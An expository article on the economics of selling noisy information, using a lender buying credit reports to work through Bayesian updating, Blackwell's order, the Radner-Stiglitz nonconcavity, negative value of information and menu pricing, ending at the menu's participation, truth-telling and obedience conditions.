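# Selling noisy information to a buyer who values it by his own beliefs

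## What is sold when information is sold

Economists who study the sale of information look at one kind of trade: a party who knows something charges another party who needs it for a decision. The seller may be a credit bureau, a market-research firm or a consultant. The buyer does not want the information for its own sake. He pays because it may lead him to choose differently, so the most he will pay depends on what he already believes. The seller need not hand over everything she knows. She can offer several versions of the same information at different prices, and she can make some of them inaccurate on purpose. The theory joins statistical decision theory, which deals with how a person should act on uncertain evidence, to mechanism design, the study of how to set rules and prices for people whose private knowledge nobody else can see. (By convention the seller is "she" and the buyer "he".)

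### A lender buys a report

In *Markets for Information*, Bergemann and Bonatti (2018) consider a lender deciding whether to grant a loan at the going rate. The borrower will either repay (state A) or default (state B), and the lender does not know which. The *state* is the unknown fact that determines the right action, which is to lend in A and refuse in B. The lender's *belief*, p, is the probability he gives to state A before he buys any information. Suppose he has read the application, talked to the borrower and arrived at p = 0.7.

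A credit bureau offers the lender a report that says either "good" or "bad" and is sometimes wrong. Suppose that 90 in 100 borrowers who will repay get a good report, and 80 in 100 who will default get a bad one. Economists call such a rule for sending messages an *experiment*, a term they took from the statistician David Blackwell. They would write this one as (0.9, 0.8), the probabilities of a correct report in state A and state B, respectively. The experiment (1, 1), which never errs, provides *full information*. The bureau sets a price for the experiment, and the lender acts on the *message*, which is the single word he reads in the report.

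Suppose the message is "bad". By Bayes' rule, the lender should weigh each state by how likely it was to produce the message he got. Out of 100 applications like this one he expects 70 repayers, 7 of whom get a bad report by mistake, and 30 defaulters, 24 of whom get the bad report they deserve. That makes 31 bad reports, 7 of them about people who would have repaid, and his belief in repayment drops from 0.7 to 7/31, or about 0.23. In symbols, the belief after a bad message is

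p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b],

where (a, b) is the experiment. A good report moves him the other way, to 63/69, or about 0.91. If he weights the two new beliefs by how often each message comes, they average back to 0.7. They have to, since a lender who expected the report to cheer him up on average ought to be more cheerful already.

What the buyer does with these beliefs depends on his payoffs. The simplest case is the *matching problem*, in which he earns 1 if his action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The lender in this example then lends whenever he believes the probability of repayment is above one half. Without the report, he would lend to everyone and be right 70 times in 100. With it, he is right 87 times in 100 (63 loans repaid and 24 defaults avoided), and he would pay for the 17 additional correct decisions.

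Now give the same report to a more confident lender, with p = 0.95. A bad message takes him down only to about 0.70, so he lends anyway. He would lend whatever came back, and the report is worth nothing to him, though it is exactly as accurate as before. (Real loans are more lopsided than the matching problem. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, a lender wants a belief above 0.8 before he lends, and then the bad report does change this man's mind.)

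In *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*, Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021) derive the buyer's belief from a starting estimate that everyone shares and a private clue of his own. They assume that this clue and the seller's message are independent given the state, and the calculation above relies on the same assumption. If the lender had reached his 0.7 by reading the same payment records that the bureau uses, a bad report would surprise him less than the calculation implies, and he would be counting the records twice.

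### The order of events

Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?*, describe the sale as a sequence which, give or take the moment of payment, is standard:

1. The seller commits to a *menu*, a list of experiments with a price for each.
2. The buyer, who knows his own belief, chooses one experiment (or none) and pays for it.
3. The seller runs the experiment and sends a message with the promised probabilities.
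4. The buyer updates his belief and acts.

In Bergemann and colleagues' model, the buyer pays at the very end, whereas in *Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) he pays before he sees anything. The two arrangements are equivalent as long as the buyer cannot back out of a price he has agreed to.

The price depends only on the experiment. The bureau cannot charge more because the report turned out bad, or take a share of the interest if the borrower repays. Li, Ravi and colleagues (2025) call this ex ante pricing in *How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally* and liken it to a subscription. In ex post pricing, the terms can depend on what the seller has found.

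The seller must set the menu before she looks at the state, because a price that depends on the state can reveal it. She might want to adjust the price after looking, since the state is also evidence of what the buyer probably believes. *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Information* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme, 2012) points out that the price then gives the information away. If a credit bureau opened the file first and charged 50 dollars for a troubled borrower and 20 for a clean one, the lender could learn which kind he had from the price, without buying the report.

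*Commitment* is the ability to bind oneself in advance. Here the seller commits to the experiment as well as the price, so she will send "bad" for 80 defaulters in 100 even if she would prefer another message after seeing the file. Falconer, Ratha and colleagues (2025), in *Selling Information in Games with Externalities*, assume commitment because the analysis becomes very hard without it. If the seller chooses her message after seeing the file, the buyer has to consider why she chose it. They grant that such commitment may be unrealistic, but defend it as a benchmark for what a sale could achieve. Sellers who cannot commit need other methods, such as releasing the information a little at a time.

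### Arrow's information paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted that information could have an ordinary market, because "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information" (*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, 1962). Arrow was writing about research, and one of his examples is a metal that elaborate tests show to resist high heat. A manufacturer cannot judge what this discovery is worth to him until he hears which metal it is, and by then he has the discovery and no reason to pay.

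Arrow saw two partial solutions. The law could give the inventor a property right in the *use* of the discovery, so that the manufacturer could hear it and still owe money for applying it. But patent law would need to be "unimaginably complex and subtle" to cover every such use. Alternatively, the buyer could pay what information of that class has been worth on average in the past. Arrow thought this was a poor solution too, because the same information may be worth different amounts to different people, and buyers who relied on an average would often make the wrong purchases.

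Selling the experiment is a more exact version of the second way out. The lender can value the report before seeing it, because the error rates and his own belief let him work out how often it will change his decision and how often the change will be right. He is still paying for an average, but it is taken over the messages he himself might receive and weighted by his own probabilities, which answers the objection about different people. And because he pays, or commits to pay, before the message exists, he cannot take it without paying.

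All of this assumes that the error rates are true. Bergemann and Bonatti say that they set aside the problem of verifying what the seller has delivered. A lender who buys a single report learns next to nothing about whether the bureau's 0.8 was honest, because even an honest bureau gives one defaulter in five a good report. A lender who buys thousands can learn more, though he never finds out what the borrowers he refused would have done. He can watch the default rate among borrowers with good reports, which ought to be 6 in 69, or about 9%. If it settles at 15%, either the bureau has been careless or his own 0.7 was too high, and he cannot tell which from the default rate alone. Bergemann and Bonatti suggest that repeated dealing makes such checks possible in some online markets, for instance where an advertiser pays for each sale that a campaign produces and can compare data quality over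 time.

Arrow also pointed out that a buyer can copy information at almost no cost and compete with the person who sold it to him. Selling in advance does not solve this problem. The basic model avoids it by having only one buyer.

### How information differs from ordinary goods

Babaioff and colleagues compare a seller who has n goods with a seller who has n bits, that is, n answers to yes-or-no questions. The seller of goods can do little more than bundle them. The seller of bits can also sell functions of them, or add noise to a bit by answering correctly only some of the time. Suppose a bureau knows whether a borrower changed jobs this year and whether he missed a payment. It could sell either fact, both, or only the answer to "is exactly one of these true?" (the XOR of the two bits). A lender who knows neither fact, and thinks each is an independent coin-flip, learns nothing about either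 one from that answer, but a lender who already knows about the job can work out whether the borrower missed a payment.

Their second difference is Arrow's point that the buyer of information typically learns its value only when he gets it. Babaioff and colleagues note that goods can also have this property. For example, a diner does not know how good a restaurant's food is, and the restaurant may offer him a taste first. They treat this as a sale of two things, a meal and some information about it.

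The third difference is that a seller of information can sometimes earn more through a conversation, in which the buyer pays a little, learns a little, and pays again. A seller of goods loses nothing by simply setting a price for each bundle. Babaioff and colleagues prove that a conversation can earn more than a single exchange only if the buyer is free to walk out halfway and his private knowledge is correlated with what the seller knows. An optimistic lender, for example, thinks a bad report unlikely, so a surcharge on bad reports looks cheap to him and expensive to a pessimist. The seller would like to exploit this difference, but a bill that depends on the message reveals the message, and a buyer who is free to leave can read the bill and go without paying. Spreading payment and disclosure over several rounds can recover some of the lost revenue.

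The crudest way to sell information ignores all three differences. The seller writes the state on a piece of paper, seals it in an envelope and names one price. Babaioff and colleagues call this the sealed envelope mechanism and describe it as usually suboptimal, a judgement that covers a very wide range of decisions and contracts. But Bergemann and colleagues report that selling full information at one price is often the best the seller can do when there are two states, two actions and a price that cannot depend on the message.

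### Noise the seller cannot remove and noise she adds

The report in the lender's example was wrong for some borrowers, and this could have been for either of two different reasons. Bergemann and Bonatti imagine a bureau with a riskiness score for each borrower. Repayers mostly score low and defaulters mostly high, but the groups overlap. Wherever the bureau draws the line between "good" and "bad", some repayers and some defaulters land on the wrong side. Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other, and no position gives (1, 1). This noise is unavoidable because it comes from the limits of what the bureau knows.

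A seller can add noise deliberately to create different versions of a product. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, sold a service called Undisclosed Debt Monitoring, which tracks a borrower's late payments, credit inquiries and bankruptcy filings between the approval of a loan and its closing date. As Bergemann and Bonatti describe it, the service came in Basic, Plus and Premium versions that differed only in how many of these red flags the lender received. Suppose, as they do, that the lender grants the loan unless he sees a flag, and that low-risk borrowers have none. Then no version leads the lender to refuse a low-risk borrower, but some high-risk borrowers get loans under every version. This is *one-sided noise*, an experiment of the form (1, b). If Premium caught 80 defaulters in 100 and Basic caught 50 (again hypothetical figures), 20 of Basic's 50 misses would be unavoidable, and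 the other 30 would be borrowers whose flags Equifax had withheld from the lender.

A seller can also add noise in both states. *Screening Frontiers* (2026) examines "truth-or-noise" experiments, which reveal the state with some probability and otherwise send a message unrelated to it. With two states, a seller who tells the truth 60% of the time and otherwise picks her message by a fair coin flip is right 80% of the time in either state. Her experiment is (0.8, 0.8), a case of *symmetric noise*.

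A missed defaulter costs the lender the same whether the bureau failed to spot him or chose not to report him, so the lender's valuation depends only on the pair (a, b). The source of the noise matters to the seller, because she cannot remove the noise that comes from what she doesn't know, but she can choose how much more to add. She adds noise to create a cheaper version for buyers who would refuse the full price, without tempting those who would pay it. Adding noise doesn't save her money, since Huang and colleagues, like most of this literature, assume that she can supply any version at zero cost.

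Much of the theory assumes that the seller observes the state and could sell full information, so the only noise is what she chooses to add. Bergemann and colleagues say in a footnote that their model does not really need this assumption, and that messages correlated with the state are enough. But the seller can offer a smaller range of experiments if her own data are imperfect.

### From traders to training data

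Deliberate noise has been part of the subject from early on. Admati and Pfleiderer (1986), in *A monopolistic market for information*, studied one seller facing many traders in the same asset. They found that she may earn more by adding different noise to each trader's signal, since otherwise trading reveals the information through the asset's price. Their seller could add only normally distributed noise, and she knew her buyers' preferences. Babaioff and colleagues dropped both restrictions in 2012, for a single buyer. Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's *The Design and Price of Information* (2018) then worked out the most profitable menu for a buyer with a private belief, two states and two actions. Bergemann and Bonatti, and Bergemann and Ottaviani, both restate its results, and most later work starts from it. Li and colleagues study problems with far too many states to list, such as the travel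 times on every road in a city. In a test on real traffic data, they reached 95% of the best possible revenue using 40 sampled states. Falconer and colleagues let the seller compete with her own customer. In *Selling supplemental information* (2025), the buyer privately knows which source he will learn from but has not yet formed a belief from it, and in *Screening Frontiers* he privately knows which decision he faces. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) deals with buyers who purchase several experiments and combine them. Huang and colleagues (revised November 2026) consider a firm that buys training data for a predictive model and chooses how to combine them with its existing data.

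## What a noisy message is worth to a given buyer

A buyer's *willingness to pay* for an experiment is the payoff he expects with it minus the payoff he expects without it. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (2025) traces this definition to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Both expectations use the buyer's own belief.

To find his payoff with the experiment, the buyer takes each possible message in turn, works out which action would then be best, and adds up the results. In the general form that Bergemann and colleagues use, the sum is

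Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ pᵢ πᵢₖ uᵢⱼ,

where pᵢ is the buyer's probability for state i, πᵢₖ is the probability of message k in that state, and uᵢⱼ is what action j earns there. The maximum stands inside the sum over messages because the buyer can choose a different action after each one. If a single action is best after every message, he could have chosen it without any message, and the experiment is worth nothing to him.

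### A formula for the matching problem

A lender who gets a one-word report has four possible plans. He can lend to everyone, refuse everyone, follow the report, or do the opposite of what it recommends. Lending to everyone is right with probability p and refusing everyone with probability 1 − p, so without a report he is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). Following the report (a, b) is right with probability pa + (1 − p)b. Doing the opposite is never the best plan as long as a + b is at least 1. (If a + b is below 1, the bureau has its labels the wrong way round, and swapping "good" and "bad" fixes that.) His willingness to pay is therefore the larger of 0 and

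pa + (1 − p)b − max(p, 1 − p).

Falconer and colleagues derive this expression for experiments with one-sided noise and note that it matches the buyer's valuation in Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's 2018 paper.

With full information the buyer is always right, so it is worth 1 − max(p, 1 − p) = min(p, 1 − p) to him. This is the probability, by his own beliefs, that he would be wrong without it. The value is highest, at 1/2, for an undecided buyer (p = 1/2), and zero for a buyer who is certain, whether or not his certainty is justified. The lender with p = 0.7 would pay 0.3 for full information and, as before, 0.17 for the report (0.9, 0.8).

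For a buyer who leans towards A, the formula rearranges into

(1 − p)b − p(1 − a).

This lender would have lent anyway, so only a bad report can change the decision and add value. A bad report prevents a mistake when the borrower would have defaulted, which happens with probability (1 − p)b. It causes a mistake when the borrower would have repaid, which happens with probability p(1 − a). With the report (0.9, 0.8), the lender avoids 24 mistakes and makes 7 new ones in 100 applications.

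### Where the errors fall

At p = 0.7, the lender's willingness to pay is 0.3b − 0.7(1 − a), or zero if that is negative. The same error rate costs him more than twice as much among repayers as among defaulters, because he expects more than twice as many repayers.

If the noise is symmetric, with accuracy x in both states, the expression equals x − 0.7. Accuracy of 0.8 is worth 0.1, and accuracy of 0.7 or less is worth nothing. The lender is already right 70% of the time, so a report that is no more accurate gives him no reason to change his decision. After a bad report of accuracy 0.8, his belief in repayment falls to 0.37 and he refuses the loan. At accuracy 0.65 it falls only to 0.56, so he still lends.

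In the one-sided experiment (1, x), every repayer gets a good report and a fraction x of defaulters get a bad one. Only defaulters get bad reports, so the lender can safely act on one. The experiment is worth 0.3x to him. Even (1, 0.1), which misses nine defaulters in ten, is worth 0.03, while a report that is right 70% of the time in both states is worth nothing.

In the mirror-image experiment, (x, 1), every defaulter gets a bad report and a fraction x of repayers get a good one. A good report proves that the borrower will repay, but it is no use to a buyer who was going to lend anyway. A bad report could change his mind, but out of every 100 borrowers, 70(1 − x) repayers get one along with the 30 defaulters. He refuses only if the defaulters outnumber these repayers, which requires x to exceed 4/7. Above that point the experiment is worth 0.7x − 0.4. At x = 0.8 that is 0.16, compared with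 0.24 for (1, 0.8).

Falconer and colleagues derive the same threshold from *obedience*, the condition that the buyer wants to take the action a message recommends. For a buyer with p above one half, the experiment (x, 1) meets this condition only if x is at least (2p − 1)/p. This threshold is 4/7 for the lender with p = 0.7 and about 0.95 for the more confident lender with p = 0.95.

These values depend on what the buyer would do without the report, which depends on his stakes as well as his belief. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns 1 and a default costs 4, so the lender needs a belief above 0.8 before he lends. At p = 0.7 he now refuses everyone without a report, and the roles of the two one-sided experiments reverse. A good report from (x, 1) is conclusive, so that experiment is worth 0.7x to him for any x above 0. The experiment (1, x) is worth something only when x exceeds 5/12,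 because below that too many borrowers with good reports would default. For problems with two states and two actions, Bergemann and colleagues place the peak value of full information at the belief where the buyer is indifferent between his actions, which for these stakes is 0.8 rather than one half.

### Buyers who rank the same experiments differently

The matching problem with equal stakes is enough to show how much buyers can disagree. The table shows how much each of four lenders would pay for each of five experiments. The experiment (1, 0) sends "good" in every state, so it contains no information.

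| Experiment | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| (1, 0.6) | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| (0.6, 1) | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rank full information highest and no information lowest. The lenders at 0.3 and 0.7 are equally sure of themselves and value full information equally, but they rank the three noisy experiments in opposite orders, which a seller can exploit when she designs her menu. Falconer and colleagues point out that the value of information depends on which way the buyer leans as well as how far his belief is from one half. The undecided lender values the three noisy experiments equally. Both kinds of error are equally likely to hurt him, so he looks only at the average of a and b, which is 0.8 in each case.

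Buyers who share a belief can also value a message differently because their payoffs differ. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* cites a result that buyers with different beliefs can be described as buyers with a common belief and different payoffs, as long as no buyer gives positive probability to something the common belief rules out. A seller who sees only what people buy cannot tell the lender at 0.7 from one who puts the probability of repayment at 0.5 but earns 1.4 for a correct loan and 0.6 for a correct refusal. Both would pay 0.7a + 0.3b − 0.7 for the message whenever that is positive.

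### Blackwell's order

In 1951 and 1953, David Blackwell showed which experiments can be ranked without knowing anything about the buyer. One experiment ranks at least as high as another if adding noise to the first can reproduce the second.

Suppose a clerk at the bureau takes the finished reports of type (0.9, 0.8) and changes one in ten good reports to bad. He picks them at random, so he changes the good reports of repayers and defaulters at the same rate. A repayer now gets a good report with probability 0.81. A defaulter gets a bad one with probability 0.82, because some of the changes correct the bureau's mistakes. The new experiment, (0.81, 0.82), is a *garbling* of the old one. A garbling "adds the same noise" in every state (*On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, 2024). One experiment ranks above another in the *Blackwell order* if some garbling of the first produces the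 second.

The clerk's version is slightly better at catching defaulters, and one might expect some buyer who cares mostly about defaulters to prefer it. None does. The lender at 0.7 values it at 0.113 instead of 0.17, and the lender at 0.3, who expects mostly defaulters, at 0.117 instead of 0.13. Blackwell's theorem guarantees this for every belief and every set of payoffs. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states it as the equivalence of three conditions:

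1. The second experiment is a garbling of the first.
2. Any pattern of actions across the states that a buyer can achieve with the second, he can also achieve with the first.
3. Every buyer, whatever his belief and payoffs, finds the first at least as valuable as the second.

Garbling a report cannot make it more valuable, because a buyer who owns the original can garble it himself by rolling a die, and so can copy anything that the owner of the garbled report does. More surprisingly, the converse also holds. If the second experiment is *not* a garbling of the first, some buyer strictly prefers it. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this by collecting every pattern of behaviour that the first experiment allows into a convex set. If the second experiment allows a pattern outside the set, a flat surface separates that pattern from the set, and the slope of the surface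 gives the belief and payoffs of a buyer who prefers the second experiment.

With two states, the order has a simple graphical form, which *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) also uses. A two-message experiment is a point (a, b) in a square. Lines from this point to the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the bureau sends the same message in both states, form a triangle with the diagonal between those corners. The triangle contains every garbling of the experiment with a + b of at least 1. For (1, 1), the triangle is the whole upper half of the square, which is why everyone agrees that full information is best. The triangle for (1, 0.6) does not contain (0.8, 0.8), because starting from (1, 0.6), a clerk who wants 0.8 accuracy about repayers can get at most 0.68 about defaulters.

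The theorem also implies a quick test, which *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) states explicitly: if two decision-makers strictly rank two experiments in opposite ways, neither experiment can be a garbling of the other. The three noisy experiments in the table are therefore unranked in Blackwell's order, which is partial, meaning that it leaves many pairs uncompared. So no measure of "how much information" each experiment contains could predict what every buyer will pay.

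Economists can rank more pairs of messages if they consider fewer kinds of decisions. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* describes an order due to Erich Lehmann that covers only *monotone* problems, in which states and actions have a natural order and higher actions suit higher states. One example is choosing how much to invest when demand might be low, medium or high. The order cannot rank the messages for the lenders in the table, because their matching problem is already monotone and they still disagree.

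### Why a little information can be worth nothing

The lender with a prior of 0.7 gains nothing as a symmetric report's accuracy rises from 50% to 70%. Each percentage point above 70% is worth 0.01 to him. For most goods, by contrast, the first unit is worth the most.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that this slow start also occurs when buyers have more than two actions. They indexed experiments by a number t, where t = 0 means no information, and asked how fast the value rises as t increases from zero. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates the theorem. It assumes finitely many states and messages, and message probabilities that change smoothly with t at zero. It also assumes that the buyer has an optimal plan that settles on the same action after every message as t shrinks to zero. Under these conditions,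 the value of information has zero slope at t = 0. If the information is ever worth something, its value must therefore show increasing returns over some range, which is the "nonconcavity" of the title.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives the simplest explanation of why a weak message can be worth nothing to a buyer with finitely many actions. Each action is best over a whole region of beliefs. If the buyer's belief starts inside a region, a weak enough message leaves it there, and he takes the same action he would have taken without the message.

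The theorem also covers buyers who respond to every message, however weak. Suppose a forecaster must announce a probability of repayment and pays a fine equal to the squared gap between this number and the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). Her best announcement is her own belief. If she initially believes the probability is ½, her expected fine is 0.25. A symmetric report with accuracy ½ + t moves her belief to ½ + t or ½ − t and cuts the expected fine by t². A report with accuracy 0.60 is therefore worth 0.01 to her, but one with accuracy 0.51 is worth only 0.0001, although she changes her announcement in both cases. Slightly better information changes the buyer's action only slightly, and a small change from an action that was already the best available gains very little.

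Suppose the forecaster can buy accuracy at a constant price c per unit of t, up to full information at t = ½. Her net gain is t² − ct, which is negative for small t. If c is below ½, she buys full information, and if it is above ½, she buys nothing. Chade and Schlee report that Radner and Stiglitz drew a general conclusion from this pattern, that demand for information jumps as its price changes and nobody buys small quantities.

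The conditions rule out two cases that matter a lot to a seller of noisy messages. One is the undecided buyer, who has p = ½ in the matching problem. Even slight evidence decides his action, so the action jumps though his belief hardly moves. In an example from Chade and Schlee, the messages improve by t in one state only, and their value rises as t/2 from t = 0.

The other case is one-sided noise. The experiment (1, x) was worth 0.3x to the lender at 0.7, so its value rises in proportion to x from the start. As x shrinks, bad reports become rarer, but each one still proves a default. One-sided noise also helps the forecaster. Starting from one half, she could buy (0.51, 0.51) or (1, 0.02), which have the same average accuracy. About one message in a hundred from the second is conclusive and saves her the entire expected fine of 0.25, so that experiment is worth about 0.0025, or 25 times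 as much as the first. A conclusive message doesn't always give an experiment value when x is small, though. The mirror image (x, 1) also has one, but "always lend" remains the best plan for the lender at 0.7 until x passes 4/7, so the value has zero slope at x = 0, as Radner and Stiglitz predict.

Chade and Schlee extended the theorem to infinitely many states and messages, and replaced the awkward assumption about the buyer's plan with separate conditions on his preferences and his information. Roughly, the theorem holds if he has a unique best action at each belief, his belief after any message approaches his starting belief as t goes to zero, and a stronger smoothness condition is met.

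Chade and Schlee also considered whether the result is an artefact of the units used to measure information. If the forecaster measures information by t² instead of t, its value becomes linear. But the cost must be expressed in the new units too, and she still buys all or nothing. They prove that no increasing change of units removes the problem once the cost is included.

Several models of information demand avoid the slow start by letting the buyer choose how many independent, normally distributed observations to take, so that information arrives quickly at first. But Chade and Schlee construct a buyer with unbounded payoffs whose value for such observations rises at an increasing rate forever. They note that Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith showed that, with finitely many states and actions, the value of an extra observation must eventually fall. Chade and Schlee conclude that the zero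 slope at the start requires severe restrictions on the available experiments, but that increasing returns of some kind are hard to exclude.

Later work separated the experiment's role in the result from the buyer's. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the experiments alone that makes the slope zero for every buyer. When the condition fails, the slope is positive for some buyer. Whitmeyer instead fixes an amount of information, measured by how far messages move beliefs on average, and lets someone choose the experiment that uses it best for the buyer's decision. The value is then concave, and the first small amount is always worth something. For the lender at 0.7, the best use of a small amount is a rare message strong enough to stop a loan, rather than frequent messages that barely move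 his belief. If someone instead picks the *least* useful experiment containing the same amount, and the buyer has finitely many actions, the slope is again zero at almost every belief. Whitmeyer's result seems to me the most useful correction here, because a seller who chooses her own noise doesn't have to use the symmetric kind.

### Can information have negative value?

A buyer's willingness to pay for a message is never negative, because he can ignore it. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) explains this geometrically. The buyer's best expected payoff is a convex function of his belief, which in the matching problem is the V-shaped max(p, 1 − p). An experiment spreads his belief around his prior, and such a spread cannot lower the average of a convex function.

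This is a claim about averages under the buyer's own belief. The report (0.9, 0.8) leads the lender whose belief is 0.7 to turn away 7 good borrowers in 100, and he buys it knowing that. But the report can make his decisions worse overall if his 0.7 is wrong. Suppose that 95% of his applicants would repay. He is right 89.5% of the time if he follows the report, but he would have been right 95% of the time by lending to everyone. He expected 17 more correct decisions in 100 and instead gets 5.5 fewer.

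The buyer must also be free to choose his response. Suppose a lender in the matching problem has a head office that makes him refuse any loan when his belief in repayment is below 0.6. If he starts at 0.7, a bad message from a symmetric report of accuracy 0.65 lowers his belief to 0.56, and he has to refuse. He is then right 65% of the time with the report, compared with 70% without it. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more information in Blackwell's sense never does harm under a fixed rule exactly when the expected loss under that rule is a concave function of belief. Choosing the best action at every belief guarantees concavity, but an arbitrary rule does not.

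The claim fails much more seriously when other people respond to what the buyer knows. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, with no costs. If they choose output at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm instead sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first firm produces 6, knowing that its rival's best reply is to cut back to 3. The second firm then earns 9, which is 7 less than before, even though its observation was free and perfectly accurate. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues open *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) with an example of this kind of first-mover advantage. They prove that almost every game can have a negative marginal value of information unless one restricts in advance how the game may change.

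Watching hurts the second firm because its rival knows about it. If the second firm could watch in secret, the first would still produce 4 and the second would lose nothing. Abraham Neyman proved in 1991 that information cannot harm a player when the others are unaware that she has it, a result that *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) summarises. People seem to understand this. In the experiment that *Strategic commitment to forgo information* describes, subjects could learn for free which of two games they were playing, and their partners saw whether they did. Subjects recognised that staying ignorant could make a partner more cooperative.

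There is no general rule about which players information hurts. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show by examples that information can benefit everyone, only its recipient, only the other player, or nobody. In a zero-sum game between players with common beliefs, a player has no reason to refuse information, but even small departures from those assumptions can give him one. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, find games with a single equilibrium in which the better-informed player earns less than his poorly informed rival. He knows more about the state, but may be less able to predict what the other player will do.

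Information can also lose its value to a buyer when everyone else in the market learns it. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) considers identical traders who hold 100 units of corn today and claims to 200 units next year in state a or 80 in state b. A trader who alone learns that a is coming can sell his claims on b, which he knows to be worthless, at the old price. Advance knowledge of the state raises his expected utility from 9.5370 to 10.2100. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once, nobody trades, and expected utility stays at 9.5370. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the news unless it can use the news to change what it produces.

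Public news can have negative value if it comes before people have insured one another. Two farmers who know that one of their crops will fail, but not whose, would agree to split the surviving harvest. Once a forecast reveals whose crop will fail, the other farmer has no reason to agree. Schlee (2001) generalizes this to competitive markets in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements*, proving that better information makes everyone worse off if total demand behaves like that of one person who owns all the wealth.

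## Pricing when the seller does not know the buyer's beliefs

If the seller knew the lender's belief p, she would charge him min(p, 1 − p) for full information. That is all it is worth to him, so the whole gain from better decisions would go to her. She would not add noise, since it could only lower the price.

The lender, however, gains by hiding his belief. If the seller asked, the lender whose belief is 0.7 would claim it was 0.95 and pay 0.05 instead of 0.3. The theory therefore assumes that the seller knows only how beliefs are distributed among potential buyers. A buyer's *type* is what he knows about himself that the seller does not, which here is p, the probability he assigns to state A. F(p) is the share of buyers whose belief is p or lower.

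### The demand curve for full information

Suppose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller offers full information at a single price t. A lender with belief p buys if min(p, 1 − p) is at least t, that is, if p lies between t and 1 − t. The share of lenders who buy is 1 − 2t, so the demand curve is a straight line that reaches zero at a price of one half. Revenue per lender is t(1 − 2t), which is highest at t = 1/4. At that price, half the lenders buy and the seller earns 1/8 per lender.

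If every lender had full information, the average gain would be 1/4. The seller collects half of that, or 1/8. The lenders who buy keep 1/16, because most of them would have paid more than 1/4. This is their *rent*, which the seller cannot collect because she doesn't know their beliefs. The remaining 1/16 is lost because lenders whose beliefs are below 1/4 or above 3/4 don't buy the information, even though it would cost nothing to supply.

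The buyers who refuse to buy information are at both ends of the range of beliefs, and the keenest buyer is in the middle, whereas for most goods those who refuse are all at one end of the scale. Zhong (2018), in *Selling Information*, points out that willingness to pay first rises and then falls as the belief increases, so buyers cannot be ranked from "low" to "high" by their beliefs.

The best single price depends on how certain lenders already are. If the density of their beliefs rises in a straight line from zero at either end to a peak at one half, the best price is about 0.29, two-thirds of lenders buy, and revenue is about 0.19. If the density instead peaks at both ends and falls in a straight line to zero at one half, most lenders are nearly certain. The best price is then 1/6, and revenue is about 0.07.

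### What limited accuracy costs the seller

Now suppose the seller's data are imperfect, so her best report is right with probability q in either state. A lender values this report at q − max(p, 1 − p) or zero, whichever is larger. Lenders who still place a positive value on the report value it at 1 − q less than full information, so the demand curve shifts down by 1 − q at positive prices.

At price t, the share of lenders who buy is 2q − 1 − 2t. Revenue is highest at a price of (2q − 1)/4, where it equals (2q − 1)²/8. When q = 0.9, the price is 0.2, 40% of lenders buy, and revenue is 0.08. Revenue is 36% lower than at q = 1 because the price and the number of buyers are each a fifth lower.

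*How to Sell Information Optimally* (Cai and Velegkas, 2020) uses the example of a report of accuracy 0.7, which lenders with beliefs below 0.3 or above 0.7 ignore. If beliefs are uniformly distributed, the best price for this report is 0.1. Only lenders with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.6 buy it, and revenue is 0.02, less than a sixth of the revenue from selling full information.

Revenue depends on the square of 2q − 1, so the same improvement in accuracy adds more revenue when the data are already good. Raising accuracy from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.005 to revenue, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.045. Radner and Stiglitz found a similar slow start in the value of information to one buyer, but here it comes partly from the number of people who buy.

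The kind of error matters less for revenue in this case. A seller whose best report is (1, 0.8) has the same average accuracy as one whose best report is (0.9, 0.9), and her best price is also 0.2. Lenders with beliefs from 1/3 to 3/4 buy at that price, so she earns 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with 0.08 for the other seller.

### What a menu has to satisfy

A seller who can supply full information may also offer noisier versions at lower prices. Let V(a, b; p) be the most a buyer with belief p would pay for the experiment (a, b), and suppose the seller intends him to buy it at price t. Her menu then has to meet three conditions.

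- *Participation*: V(a, b; p) − t ≥ 0, so he would rather buy than go without.
- *Truth-telling*: V(a, b; p) − t ≥ V(a′, b′; p) − t′ for every other experiment (a′, b′) on the menu, at its price t′.
- *Obedience*: pa ≥ (1 − p)(1 − b) and (1 − p)b ≥ p(1 − a), so he wants to lend after "good" and refuse after "bad".

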